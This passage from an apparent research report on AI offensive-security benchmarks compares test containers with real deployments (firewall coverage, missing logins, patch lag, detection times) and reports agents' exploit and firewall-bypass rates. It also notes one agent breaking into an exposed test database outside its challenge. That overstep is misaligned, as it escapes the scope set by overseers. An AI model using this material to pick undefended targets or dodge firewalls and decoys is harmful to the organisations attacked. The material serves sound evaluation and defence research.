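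One change in version 2.0 of the benchmark makes the targets less like deployed software. Three tasks use LoLLMS, and a single installation of it can contain several catalogued flaws. The builders locked different settings in each task so that an agent could not solve all three in the same way, and they switched on code execution in one. This isolates each flaw for measurement, but an ordinary installation of the same release would have all of its flaws together, and an attacker could pick the easiest. The builders also removed the secrets that agents must find from the published files. The benchmark now generates them when the container starts, so a model cannot have memorised them in training.

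A CVE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without a version number, because a difference between two published scores may come from the targets as well as from the agents. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own instructions between attempts, used version 2.1. It notes that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. Inspect Evals copied its files from an earlier state of the project and lacks some later changes.

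### Vulhub and the Apache example

Several benchmarks take targets from Vulhub, a free public collection of vulnerable software environments. A user can start each environment with one command. Its directory contains the configuration and a guide to reproducing the flaw. The guides are public, so a model's training data may include them. People use Vulhub to see flaws work, so its contributors have a reason to choose settings that make the flaws exploitable.

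CVE-2021-41773 shows how much the settings matter. It is a flaw in version 2.4.49 of Apache HTTP Server, a program that delivers web pages. A web server normally delivers only the files in the directories its owner has assigned to the site, but a mistake in how version 2.4.49 handled file paths let visitors request files elsewhere on the machine.

An access rule determines whether the server then hands over those files. *CVE-2021-41773* (Eissing, 2021), Apache's advisory announcing the flaw, states that requests can succeed if the rule "require all denied" does not protect the files. The later entry in GCVE's vulnerability database, *FKIE_CVE-2021-41773* (2021), calls this rule the usual default. It also describes a more serious outcome, in which an attacker may be able to run code on the machine if the owner has enabled CGI, a feature that lets the web server run programs, for the affected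 paths.

| Condition | Apache's usual default | Needed to read files | Needed to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Varies by installation | 2.4.49 | 2.4.49 |
| Access to files outside the site's directories | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |
| CGI on the affected paths | Depends on the owner's setup | Not needed | Enabled |

Apache 2.4.49 contains the faulty code, but the attack fails under the default access rule. Vulhub's container for this flaw therefore has to allow access that Apache normally denies. A container meant to demonstrate code execution also needs CGI. BlueTeamSteve (2021), in *Vulnerable docker images for CVE-2021-41773 Apache path traversal*, a set of containers published the day after the advisory, also warns that the flaw applies only to 2.4.49 with specific non-default settings.

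However, GCVE reports that attackers have exploited the flaw in practice, so some owners must have relaxed the rule. The container resembles their servers much more closely than it resembles the rest. As an illustration with invented numbers, if 1,000 servers run 2.4.49 and 50 of them have the relaxed rule, *c* is 0.05. An agent that succeeds in 60% of container runs would then succeed on at most 3% of the 1,000 servers through this flaw, assuming the exploit works as often as in the test. Among the 50 exposed servers, the maximum would be 60%. Readers can't tell which percentage is relevant from a report that gives only the CVE number and the software version.

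The version can also mislead in the other direction. Apache's fix in 2.4.50 was incomplete, and the remaining problem has its own identifier, CVE-2021-42013, so a server updated to that release could still be exploitable. Releases before 2.4.49 never had the original flaw.

### BountyBench and CyberGym

BountyBench is one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's estimates. Its researchers installed 25 open-source systems, set up their servers and filled their databases. They then added 40 flaws that had earned the people who reported them bounties of between $10 and $30,485. The agent therefore attacks an installation that the researchers made. The bounties are good evidence that the flaws are real and that the code's owners cared about them, but not of how other organisations have configured the same software.

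CyberGym's targets are less like deployed services. The benchmark has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, the agent receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input must cause a fault in the vulnerable version and none in the repaired one. The agent doesn't have to get through a network, a login or a filter, because the test feeds the input straight to the program.

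The program also differs from the one that users run. CyberGym's builds contain error detectors, which are checks that the compiler inserts to stop the program at the first memory fault. Shipped software rarely has them because they slow it down. Without a detector, a program may read slightly past the end of a piece of memory and keep running, so an input that scores in CyberGym might have no visible effect on the shipped version. A detector can also hide what an attacker could do next, because taking over a program requires it to keep running after the fault. CyberGym therefore tests whether an agent can reach a flaw, and its scores are not rates of successful break-ins. ExploitGym, which a later section covers, uses rebuilt programs instead.

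### The targets compared

The table compares three of these target sources on the five parts of the realism gap. It leaves out BountyBench, whose 25 systems vary too much to summarise in one column.

| Difference | CVE-Bench | Vulhub | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Chosen so that the flaw works, with changes to the application's code in the Cacti tasks | Chosen so that the flaw works, sometimes against the default | Special build with error detectors |
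| Filtering in front | No WAF | Usually none | Not applicable, since the agent submits an input directly |
| Authentication | Login pages in 24 tasks, but the agent receives an ordinary account | Depends on the application | Not applicable |
| Logging and response | Some logs, read only by the grader | Usually no response | No response |
| Operating system protections | Mostly those of Docker and the host | Mostly those of Docker and the host | Error detectors change what happens after a memory fault |

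Inspecting the files can show that a protection is missing, but not how much difference it would have made. CVE-Bench has no WAF in front of any target, and a WAF would probably help more in some tasks than in others. The flaw in the WordPress course add-on is a missing permission check, so a request that exploits it may look much like one from a real instructor, and a filter that searches for suspicious content could let it through. Several other tasks involve database attacks that WAFs are designed to recognise. A filter might stop those, or the agent might find another way to reach its goal. To measure the effect, researchers have to run the same agent against the same flaw with and without the protection, as PACEbench does with firewalls.

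## What protections deployed services have

Many deployed services lack the same protections that test containers lack, which weakens the argument that container tests overstate an agent's ability. More than half of large companies' public web addresses appear to have no web application firewall. Some kinds of software usually have no login when they face the internet. About a third of the vulnerable copies of software that attackers are known to target remain unpatched four weeks after an official warning. But protection varies so much between organisations, and even within one, that these averages describe few services.

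### How many sites have a WAF

CyCognito, which sells software for finding an organisation's exposed systems, looked for web application firewalls (WAFs) on more than 500,000 internet-facing assets of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Its report, *Over 50% of Enterprise External Assets Lack WAF Protection, Including PII Pages*, covers January to June 2025. CyCognito found no WAF on 52.3% of cloud-hosted assets and 66.4% of the others. Among pages that collect personal data, such as logins and checkouts, it found no WAF on 39.3% of those hosted in the cloud and 63.4% of the others.

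CyCognito removed parked domains and placeholder pages, then used software that recognises more than 150 WAF products. Any WAF it didn't recognise would count as missing, so the figures for missing WAFs may be too high, and CyCognito benefits commercially from finding gaps. The surveyed companies have large security budgets, though. The survey doesn't cover small businesses, which have less to spend but can get some protection free from their network provider.

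Coverage also varies within a company, so a WAF on a bank's payment page is weak evidence that the bank's other websites have one. The average company in the survey ran 12 different WAF products. When CyCognito examined a dozen well-known companies by hand, it found busy applications with no WAF alongside flagship applications that had one. An earlier CyCognito survey found that only 26% of online shops' assets that handle personal data lacked a WAF.

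*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) looked up a million popular domains from a list dated 25 February 2026, obtained network addresses for 893,411 of them and matched those addresses to network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai. This shows which sites could easily switch on a WAF, but not which ones have done so, because a site that uses Cloudflare only for speed looks the same as one that uses it to block attacks. These companies also sell bot detection, which can block researchers' scanners, so surveys that rely on scanning may miss well-defended sites.

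### How often a WAF stops an exploit

The security company Miggo tested leading WAFs against exploits for more than 360 CVEs. According to Miggo's *Beat the Bypass* (2026), the WAFs' default rules failed to stop 52% of them. ThreatCluster's *Scworld Default WAF Rules Inadequate Against Major CVE Exploits*, an automated news summary, dates the flaws to between January 2024 and October 2025. Miggo sells a product that writes extra WAF rules for specific flaws, so it has an interest in showing that the default rules are poor.

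Miggo chose flaws for its study that were severe, affected common components and had exploit tools available, so they are relevant to attackers but not a random sample of CVEs. It also describes them as flaws that a WAF should be able to stop, so the failure rate would probably be higher in a sample that included other flaws. Miggo's summary doesn't name the products tested or give the share of legitimate requests that its own rules would block. It is also inconsistent about how much those rules help. In one place they raise total coverage to about 91%, and in another they block about 91% of the exploits that the default rules missed, which would make total coverage about 95%.

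Miggo also found that vendors took 41 days on average to publish a rule for a specific CVE. Some protection is available much sooner. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* describes newly disclosed flaws in two widely used web development tools. Rules that Cloudflare had written for earlier flaws already covered the new denial-of-service flaws and were on by default for all customers of its managed rules, including those on the free plan. Cloudflare still urged customers to update the software immediately.

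WAFs do better in independent tests, but these tests are easier because they use SQL injection, a common attack on an application's database, rather than a range of catalogued flaws. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested ModSecurity, a widely used WAF, with the default rules from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. An automated scanner sent 901 malicious inputs to a training application, and ModSecurity detected 87.9% of them. This result was a baseline for the paper's own detector, which caught 96.9%. A scanner's inputs are fairly standard, so an attacker who adapts to the filter may get more of them through.

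That test doesn't show how many legitimate requests ModSecurity would have blocked. In *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), the default rules caught 63.85% of attacks with the threshold set so that the WAF wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests. *ModSec-Learn* (2024) used the same 1% limit and found that the default level did better than the next stricter level, which caught 75.45%. In both studies, adding rules mainly increased false alarms. Even at the 1% limit, a shop that receives a million legitimate requests a day would turn away 10,000 of them, so owners have a good reason to keep their WAFs lenient.

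Rules written for one CVE can also flag requests from ordinary visitors. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents Encore, a system that turns published exploits into rules for finding attacks in logs. Its rules found 43 of 45 CVEs. The researchers also sent 736 harmless requests to applications affected by three CVEs, and Encore's request rules flagged 27 of them (3.7%). Rules from Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, flagged the same 27. In a log search, a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. If a web application firewall (WAF) enforced the same rule, it would block the visitor from using the page.

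Multiplying coverage by effectiveness gives a rough estimate of how much WAFs reduce *r*, the chance that an agent's requests reach the vulnerable code. Of a large company's cloud assets, 47.7% have a WAF. If those WAFs stop 48% of exploits, they stop about 23% of attempts overall. With ModSecurity's 87.9% instead, they stop about 42%. If WAFs were the only protection, *r* would then be between 0.58 and 0.77, or up to 0.84 for assets outside the cloud. This assumes that vulnerable applications are as likely as others to have a WAF and that the agent doesn't retry a blocked exploit in another form. On these figures, the lack of WAFs in tests would explain only a small part of a tenfold difference between test and field results. WAFs can have a much larger effect on the sites that have them. In *PACEbench* (2025), no agent solved a target behind a WAF.

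### Missing logins and default passwords

The most thorough count of services that lack a login is several years old. For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses on 3 June 2021, looking for 18 programs with powerful administrative functions. They found about 2.5 million hosts running at least one of these programs, and 4,221 of those hosts (0.17%) let anyone use the administrative functions without a login. The share varied widely by program.

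| Program | Hosts found | Open without a login | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker (containers) | 893 | 73.6% | Open |
| Hadoop (large-scale data processing) | 923 | 60.2% | Open |
| Jupyter Notebook (interactive code) | 9,549 | 3.3% | Open until a 2016 release |
| Consul (cluster management) | 9,447 | 2.0% | Closed |
| phpMyAdmin (databases) | 184,968 | 0.2% | Closed |
| Kubernetes (container management) | 706,235 | 0.1% | Closed |
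| WordPress (websites) | 1,462,625 | 0.02% | Open until the owner finishes installation |

Most owners seem to keep the default settings. Changing the defaults in new releases helps, but only partly. After Jupyter Notebook began requiring a password, many users looked for ways to remove the requirement, and most of the open copies in the scan were running releases from shortly after the change.

Karl and colleagues rescanned the open hosts every three hours. After four weeks, more than half were still online and open, 43.2% had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 3.2% had stayed online with the problem fixed. Some of that last group may have appeared fixed because an attacker had completed an unfinished installation and locked out the owner.

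More recent studies also find high rates in particular kinds of software. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) examined Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for quick access. Of the 79,664 Redis hosts listed on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, 75% gave out server information without a login. Carefully run databases usually sit on internal networks, where Shodan can't reach them, so careless owners are overrepresented in the list and the 75% figure doesn't apply to all Redis databases.

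Honeypots can inflate such counts further. Researchers and security companies set up these decoy machines to attract attackers, and make many of them look unprotected. Misconfigured networks cause similar errors. Karl and colleagues excluded 3 million hosts that seemed to accept connections on every port but ran none of the expected programs. They found a relevant program on fewer hosts than they excluded for this reason.

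Two studies cover servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used security search engines to find about 7,973 live servers, and 40.55% of them offered their tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used eleven public sources and confirmed 464 servers on 21 July, of which 106 (23%) let anyone use their tools. Three days later, the same software confirmed only 296 servers. Both percentages are imprecise, and some operators may intend their servers to be public, but missing logins are common in this new kind of software.

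Default passwords are harder to count because checking one means logging in to a stranger's machine, so Karl and colleagues left them out. Authorised tests do find them, including the test of a live university network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), but organisations that agree to a test aren't a random sample.

### How long known flaws stay open

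Verizon's annual data breach report for 2026, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), covers how quickly about 13,000 organisations fixed flaws on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

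Part of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion Qualys records from four yearly reports, counted by instance (one flaw on one machine). In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no prospect of a fix. Customers had fixed only 12.1% before the listing.

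Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to repair. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it measures something different. If an organisation has a flaw on 50 machines, it can repair most of them in a week and still take two months to reach the last one, and an attacker may need only that last machine.

These figures cover office computers and internal servers as well as public websites. They also come from organisations that pay somebody to look for flaws, and those without scanners may well be slower to fix them. Customers repaired more than ever, and Abbasi attributes the slower progress to the number of instances, which grew nearly eightfold in four years. Automatic updates can avoid this bottleneck. In the 2021 scan, Karl and colleagues found that half the copies of website software such as WordPress, which updates itself, were less than about a month old, while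 half the database and server control panels dated from before September 2019.

Owners who patch slowly may be careless in other ways too. Karl and colleagues found some evidence of this. Hosts that didn't require a login generally ran older software than hosts that did, though this is partly because some old versions had unsafe defaults.

### Flaws that need a particular setting

For catalogued flaws, *c* (the share of vulnerable copies configured so that the flaw works) has rarely been measured directly, because an outsider usually can't see the relevant settings without attacking the server.

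In the missing-login data, Consul was open to attackers only if its owner had switched on one of two options, and 2.0% of Consul hosts were set up that way. phpMyAdmin was open only if its owner had explicitly allowed empty passwords, which was true of 0.2% of hosts. These are design choices rather than CVEs, but they show how rare a dangerous non-default setting can be. A *c* of a few per cent or less is plausible for a flaw like the Apache one, which the usual default blocks, but *c* can exceed one half for software that is dangerous by default, such as Hadoop in 2021.

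Other evidence is weaker. In its earlier survey, CyCognito lowered the priority of 32% of the vulnerabilities it found after considering their context. A lower priority may mean the flaw can't be exploited there, or only that the machine is unimportant, so this isn't an estimate of *c*. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) searched the public code of 14,353 MCP servers for risky patterns but didn't run the servers or contact deployed copies. It calls its findings risk indicators rather than verified exploits.

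### How often intrusions go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google company, investigates intrusions. In its 2025 cases, the victim noticed the intrusion first 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in 14%. That last figure rose to 44% in ransomware cases, because the attackers wanted to be paid. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone discovered it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median at 122 days for espionage and for North Korean operatives who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences.

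The figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and investigated. An attack that a security team stops in five minutes is unlikely to become a Mandiant case, which makes defenders look slower than they are. Intrusions that nobody notices are also missing, which makes defenders look faster. The data therefore can't give *u*, the chance that an agent finishes before anyone stops it, but they show that many intruders had days to work.

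A public web server may have less monitoring than an office computer. CISA reviewed a breach at a US federal agency and found that the intruders went unnoticed for three weeks. The agency had missed an alert from a server running GeoServer, a mapping program, and its web server had no endpoint protection, which is software that monitors a single machine for signs of an intruder.

### Two security teams, two outcomes

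CISA also runs red-team exercises, in which its staff attack an organisation that has asked for a test. In a 2023 exercise at a federal agency, the team stayed on the network for five months before CISA told the agency's security operations centre, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. After learning which known flaw the team had used to get in, the agency took two weeks to deal with it.

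In August 2026, CISA described two exercises that it had run at the same time with similar methods, one at a government-sector organisation and one at a water-sector organisation. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the team got into both by sending deceptive emails to staff. At the water organisation, the security operations centre isolated the three affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, nobody stopped the team, which reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. It also read the security staff's emails to check whether they had noticed the intrusion.

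The government organisation's detection software produced alerts about the intrusion, but the SOC was also receiving thousands of false alarms, some of them rated more serious than the real alerts. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the organisation had several SOCs that used different tools and couldn't see each other's systems, and that it had no written procedure for passing a problem on. When staff did look at alerts from the red team's activity, they couldn't work out who owned the system and marked the alerts as false. At the water organisation, analysts investigated alerts, worked with the engineers and rebuilt affected machines. CISA attributes the different outcomes mostly to tuning the alerts and giving staff the authority to act on them, which an inventory of security products would not show.

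The government organisation also had a web application with a default password, and the team used the application to send its emails from a trusted internal address. This would not have worked in a benchmark with random administrator passwords.

The water organisation blocked the red team's first attempts, but its own IT contacts then gave the team access to a machine so that the exercise could continue. The team went on to gain full control of the organisation's network accounts and reach its cloud services. Defenders detected the team again at a machine that controlled access to the industrial equipment, and they isolated it. That machine had no outbound internet access, which had already kept the team's software from running. Neither organisation had access controls for the accounts that its cloud applications use, and Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very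 Different SOC Maturity* (2026) notes that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use Microsoft's feature for this.

Two volunteer organisations are too few to show how common either outcome is. The testers were human and started with office computers, so the times of 2 to 20 minutes may not apply to an agent attacking a web application. The exercises do show that *u* can differ greatly between organisations with SOCs, and that a good SOC may stop the first step of an attack more reliably than the later ones.

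### Which deployments resemble the container

The closest match to a single-service target is a web application with no WAF, no login in front of it and nobody reading its alerts. Neglected small sites fit this description, though the surveys contain little data on how many there are. Many secondary applications at large companies, especially outside the cloud, also fit it, as do administrative tools put on the internet with unsafe defaults. For these targets, *r* and *u* may be close to 1, so the container score is a reasonable estimate of how often the agent will succeed through the tested flaw, as long as the flaw works in the owner's configuration. The agent could do better if there is also a default password.

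Flagship applications and payment pages are less like the test container because they are more likely to have a WAF and may have a team that responds within minutes. The difference is greatest when the flaw is also behind a login or when exploiting it produces traffic that the WAF easily recognises. If the flaw depends on a rare setting, the container differs from almost every deployment, including neglected ones.

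Large organisations usually have both kinds of service, and the container is a better model of their forgotten applications than of their main websites.

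## Experiments that add firewalls, other hosts and a wider scope

Extra machines and a wider scope make an agent spend more effort finding something it can break into, but more attempts recover much of the lost performance. A web application firewall (WAF) or a well-placed decoy can make the attack fail outright, in which case repeating it helps little. Researchers have measured both effects by adding hosts or defenses around single-service targets. The evidence on firewalls is thin because it comes from only three targets and because a rerun with newer models gives contradictory results.

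### PACEbench

*PACEbench*, which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions published in October 2025, places catalogued flaws in increasingly complex surroundings. It starts with 17 single targets, each a web application with one flaw. They come from Vulhub and iChunqiu, a Chinese platform where people practise break-ins. iChunqiu has human pass rates for 15 of the flaws, ranging from 30% for the Apache flaw CVE-2021-41773 to 86.5% for a database attack.

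To succeed, the agent must find a "flag", a random text that the benchmark generates for the run and hides in a file or database. Many models made up flags, and the grader rejected them. The other 15 tasks add surroundings:

- *Mixed hosts* (seven tasks) run several applications side by side. One task has a single vulnerable application next to up-to-date copies of WordPress and Gitea, a program for storing code. Another has three vulnerable applications next to the same two safe ones. The remaining five have three vulnerable applications each and no safe ones.
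- *Chains* (five tasks) have three flaws each, and the agent can reach some machines only through others that it has already broken into. In one chain, the builders repaired a login flaw so that the agent would need a password from the previous application.
- *Defended targets* (three tasks) put a WAF in front of an application with a simple, known flaw, and every request has to pass through it. The three WAFs are ModSecurity with the OWASP rules, Naxsi and Coraza, each in its latest stable version.

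An agent gets five attempts at each task and solves it if any attempt succeeds. Each attempt allows up to 80 steps for a task with a single target and up to 150 for any other task.

The researchers tested seven models with their own agent program, PACEagent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 0.412 on single targets (7 of 17), 0.263 on mixed hosts and 0.267 on chains. No model got past any of the firewalls. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B solved only one or two single targets, partly because the history of the attack no longer fit in their context windows. All seven models are far behind current ones, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest.

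The scores for mixed hosts and chains seem to be shares of flags, not of tasks. If each vulnerable application has one flag, the mixed-host tasks contain 19 flags and the chains contain 15, and Claude's scores would be 5 of 19 and 4 of 15. A model could therefore score 0.267 on chains without completing any of them. The researchers report that agents usually broke into the first server and then got stuck.

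The fall from 0.412 (7 of 17) to 0.263 (5 of 19) is also weak evidence that safe hosts confuse agents, and it could easily be chance. Only two of the seven mixed-host tasks include any safe hosts, and the researchers' main example comes from a task that has none. In that example, several models could exploit a flaw in a single target, but none could do so in the mixed task. The text says this task contains safe hosts, but the task's list of contents shows only three vulnerable applications. Agents also had 150 steps for those three applications, or 50 each, compared with 80 for a single target, so they may have run out.

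The results table also contains errors. It lists a total of 0.185 for GPT-5-mini, but the benchmark's formula gives about 0.244, which would put it slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.241. GPT-5-mini's chain score of 0.316 doesn't match any whole number of flags out of 15. In an appendix, the researchers explain leaving out Claude 4 by saying both that it did better than Claude 3.7 and that it did worse. These errors make the ranking of the models unreliable, but they don't affect the scores of zero behind the firewalls.

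Those zeros come from three tasks, though, and an agent able to get past half of all such firewalls would still fail all three about one time in eight. *PACEbench* also does not test the defended applications with their firewalls removed, so some weaker models may have failed because they could not exploit the flaw, not because of the firewall. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved nothing even on undefended targets.

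WAFs did much worse in Miggo's tests than in PACEbench's defended tasks, probably because Miggo's tests covered a wider range of flaws and PACEbench's flaws were simple. An attacker who can choose among several flaws may find one that the firewall doesn't detect.

### Newer models on the same tasks

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with ten newer models. They used CAI, an open-source agent program also tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the 2025 study. In that study, CAI scored 0.18 lower than PACEagent on single targets, 0.05 lower on mixed hosts and 0.20 lower on chains. The third column below shows approximate CAI scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, calculated by subtracting these differences from its PACEagent scores.

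| Scenario | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with PACEagent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with CAI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with CAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single targets | 0.412 | about 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Mixed hosts | 0.263 | about 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Chains | 0.267 | about 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Behind a WAF | 0 | 0 | 0.33 in the table, 0 in the text |

With the same agent program and limits, the newer Claude scored more than twice as high as the older one on single targets and about three quarters higher on mixed hosts. On chains it found about two flags instead of one. The agent program also mattered, because the older Claude with PACEagent did better on chains than the newer one with CAI.

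Extra hosts lowered some models' scores more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.59 on single targets to 0.37 on mixed hosts, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.41 to 0.37. A model whose score drops little when other applications are present may be better at choosing targets, but each scenario had fewer than 20 flags, so one or two lucky finds could produce this pattern.

The firewall results contradict each other. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each score 0.333 on the defended targets, meaning each got past one of the three WAFs. According to the text, no model got past any of them. The table is internally consistent, because its overall scores include these successes (Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.335 would otherwise be 0.269). The text may be left over from the 2025 paper, which reached the same conclusion in similar words. But a success by MiniMax-M2.1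 would be surprising, because it found only about one flag on mixed hosts and none in chains. It is therefore unclear whether these three models each got past one WAF or none in early 2026.

### Searching a whole domain

Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, compared a named target with a wider scope in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* (January 2026). Their ten web challenges imitate real incidents at companies including an airline, a bank and a domain registrar. An experienced human tester solved all ten beforehand. Given the address of each target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine.

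Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10, including failed runs. Companies had paid between $2,000 and $27,500 for reports of seven of the nine original flaws. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the agent and adapting it to a target, which would be a large part of the total for a single attack but a small part for thousands of attacks.

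Wiz and Irregular then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. The agents often found several flags but not all nine. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as before, but still roughly $1 to $10. The agents jumped between sites and ran superficial tests, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising signs. The domain contained ten deliberately vulnerable sites, so the agents had many chances to find something. At a company with one vulnerable site among several hundred, the extra cost could be much higher.

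The agents failed the tenth challenge in every run, although the target was named. The solution required a password that the company had accidentally left in the history of its public code, but the agents attacked the website without looking there. A target's surroundings can contain an easy way in as well as obstacles, but an agent benefits only if it searches them. In another run, an agent found a flag in a test-system database that a configuration error had left open. Wiz and Irregular closed the gap afterwards because the agent had broken into the test system instead of solving the challenge.

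They also asked an agent to find out how an attacker had entered a customer's server in a real incident. It started with three directories that an earlier scan had found (about five, according to Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, the company's version of the same study). The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and took about five minutes to find a management page with a default password. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human had seen the agent fail and used a much longer list of possible pages. The agent might also have done better without the directories, which kept it focused on the wrong part of the server.

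### Searching inside a large application

A single web application can also be difficult to search. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 real web applications with 110 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the researchers had added the other 36. An agent had 150 steps and up to two hours per application. Given only the application's address, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found and exploited an average of 16.1% of the vulnerabilities per run. With hints about their location and type, it exploited 33.0%.

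Most of the six systems gained much more from knowing which pages were vulnerable than from also knowing the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 did worse on pages that took more interactions to reach, finding 35% of the flaws two interactions from the front page and 11% of those six away. CVE-Bench's targets are also full applications, but its agents need to achieve only one of eight outcomes, while this test counts every flaw separately.

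An attacker doesn't need to find every flaw either. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the 110 flaws (28%), but these were spread over 12 of the 15 applications, so an attacker looking for any weakness would have found one in 80% of them. The rate of useful break-ins would be lower, because not every flaw would let an attacker take over a server. But agents also found valid flaws that weren't on the researchers' list and didn't count towards the score, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

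*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tests five agents separately on finding flaws and exploiting them. Given accurate information about the vulnerability, agents exploited up to 90.0% of the flaws. When they had to search for themselves, they generally found only about half. An agent that exploited 90% of that half would succeed on about 45% of all the flaws. A test that gives the agent a description of the flaw, as CVE-Bench's one-day setting does, removes most of this search and can produce a score about twice as high.

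### Decoys that divert an attacker

Decoys can also make the search fail, by giving the agent something false to find. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) added decoys to all 40 CVE-Bench targets. Before the attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages, credentials and hints. A separate program, the router, then monitors incoming requests. Once a visitor uses a decoy or sends a suspicious request to a part of the site the plan marks as risky, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

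The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions in 2026. ARTEX ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither attacker was told the application's name or what the flaw was, or given an account.

| Attacker and tasks | Broke into the real target, no decoys | Broke into the real target, with decoys | Broke into only the copy |
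|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The first column also shows that agents have improved. In the 2025 CVE-Bench study, the best GPT-4o agent solved about 10% of the tasks without a description of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 65% with one run per task and no account.

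With the decoys in place, many of ARTEX's exploits still worked, but on the copy. In the model from earlier, *e* stayed fairly high while *r*, the chance that requests reach the vulnerable code, fell to nearly zero. On CVE-Bench, the router identified ARTEX after a median of 6 requests and 27 seconds, long before a human on call could have responded. Claude's successes fell from 5 to 1 under a second configuration, which added more rules and a language model that created new decoys during the attack, but that difference is too small to be statistically significant.

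Roh and colleagues developed the decoys by watching Claude attack the same 40 tasks, so the first result probably overstates how well the decoys work. The effect was just as strong on the 20 new tasks, which are a better test. Nine of the 40 ARTEX runs on CVE-Bench with the first set of decoys were missing or invalid, mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool. None of the recorded runs broke into the real target.

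Routing was easier in this test than it would be on a live site, because all of the attacker's requests arrived through a separate entrance and the router never had to tell visitors apart. In 117 runs, the router never sent an automated visitor to the fake site, but that visitor only followed ordinary links, while real customers also log in, search and upload files. If the router misclassified a customer as an attacker, the customer would stay on the fake site until somebody noticed.

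Other decoy systems leave the path to the real target open and rely on the agent preferring the bait. *AgentSnare* (2026) tested this on 15 CVE-Bench tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, running each combination of task and model three times. Roh and colleagues report that no agent broke into the real target in the AgentSnare runs, but a similar system, AgentTrap, reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The design and placement of the bait seem to matter a great deal when the real target is still reachable.

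*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) shows this on a very small scale. A locally run model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy placed beside a real leak of a secret key, and used the leaked key to copy the protected records. Ghifiardi then ran a smaller model in 20 sessions against each of three versions of the target. The model copied the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place and in none with the leak removed. It also copied none when a fake key replaced the leak, and in 19 of those sessions the fake key let the system identify and block the attacker.

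The decoy therefore detected the attacker but prevented nothing that removing the leak hadn't already prevented. Removing the leak is more like patching a flaw than adding protection around it, so this result doesn't conflict with those on CVE-Bench, where the flaw remained. In a separate test on a cloud server, an alert from a decoy cut off the attacker's access within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. That was a single run with a scripted attacker. In another run, a legitimate AI agent took the bait although it already had the correct key, and the system blocked it.

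### What more attempts can recover

The model c × r × e × u starts when an agent attacks a particular copy through a particular flaw. Searching comes before that and mainly changes how many copies the agent attacks for a given amount of money or time, while a filter changes *r*. An agent that overlooked a flaw may find it on the next run, but a firewall that blocks an exploit will usually block it again.

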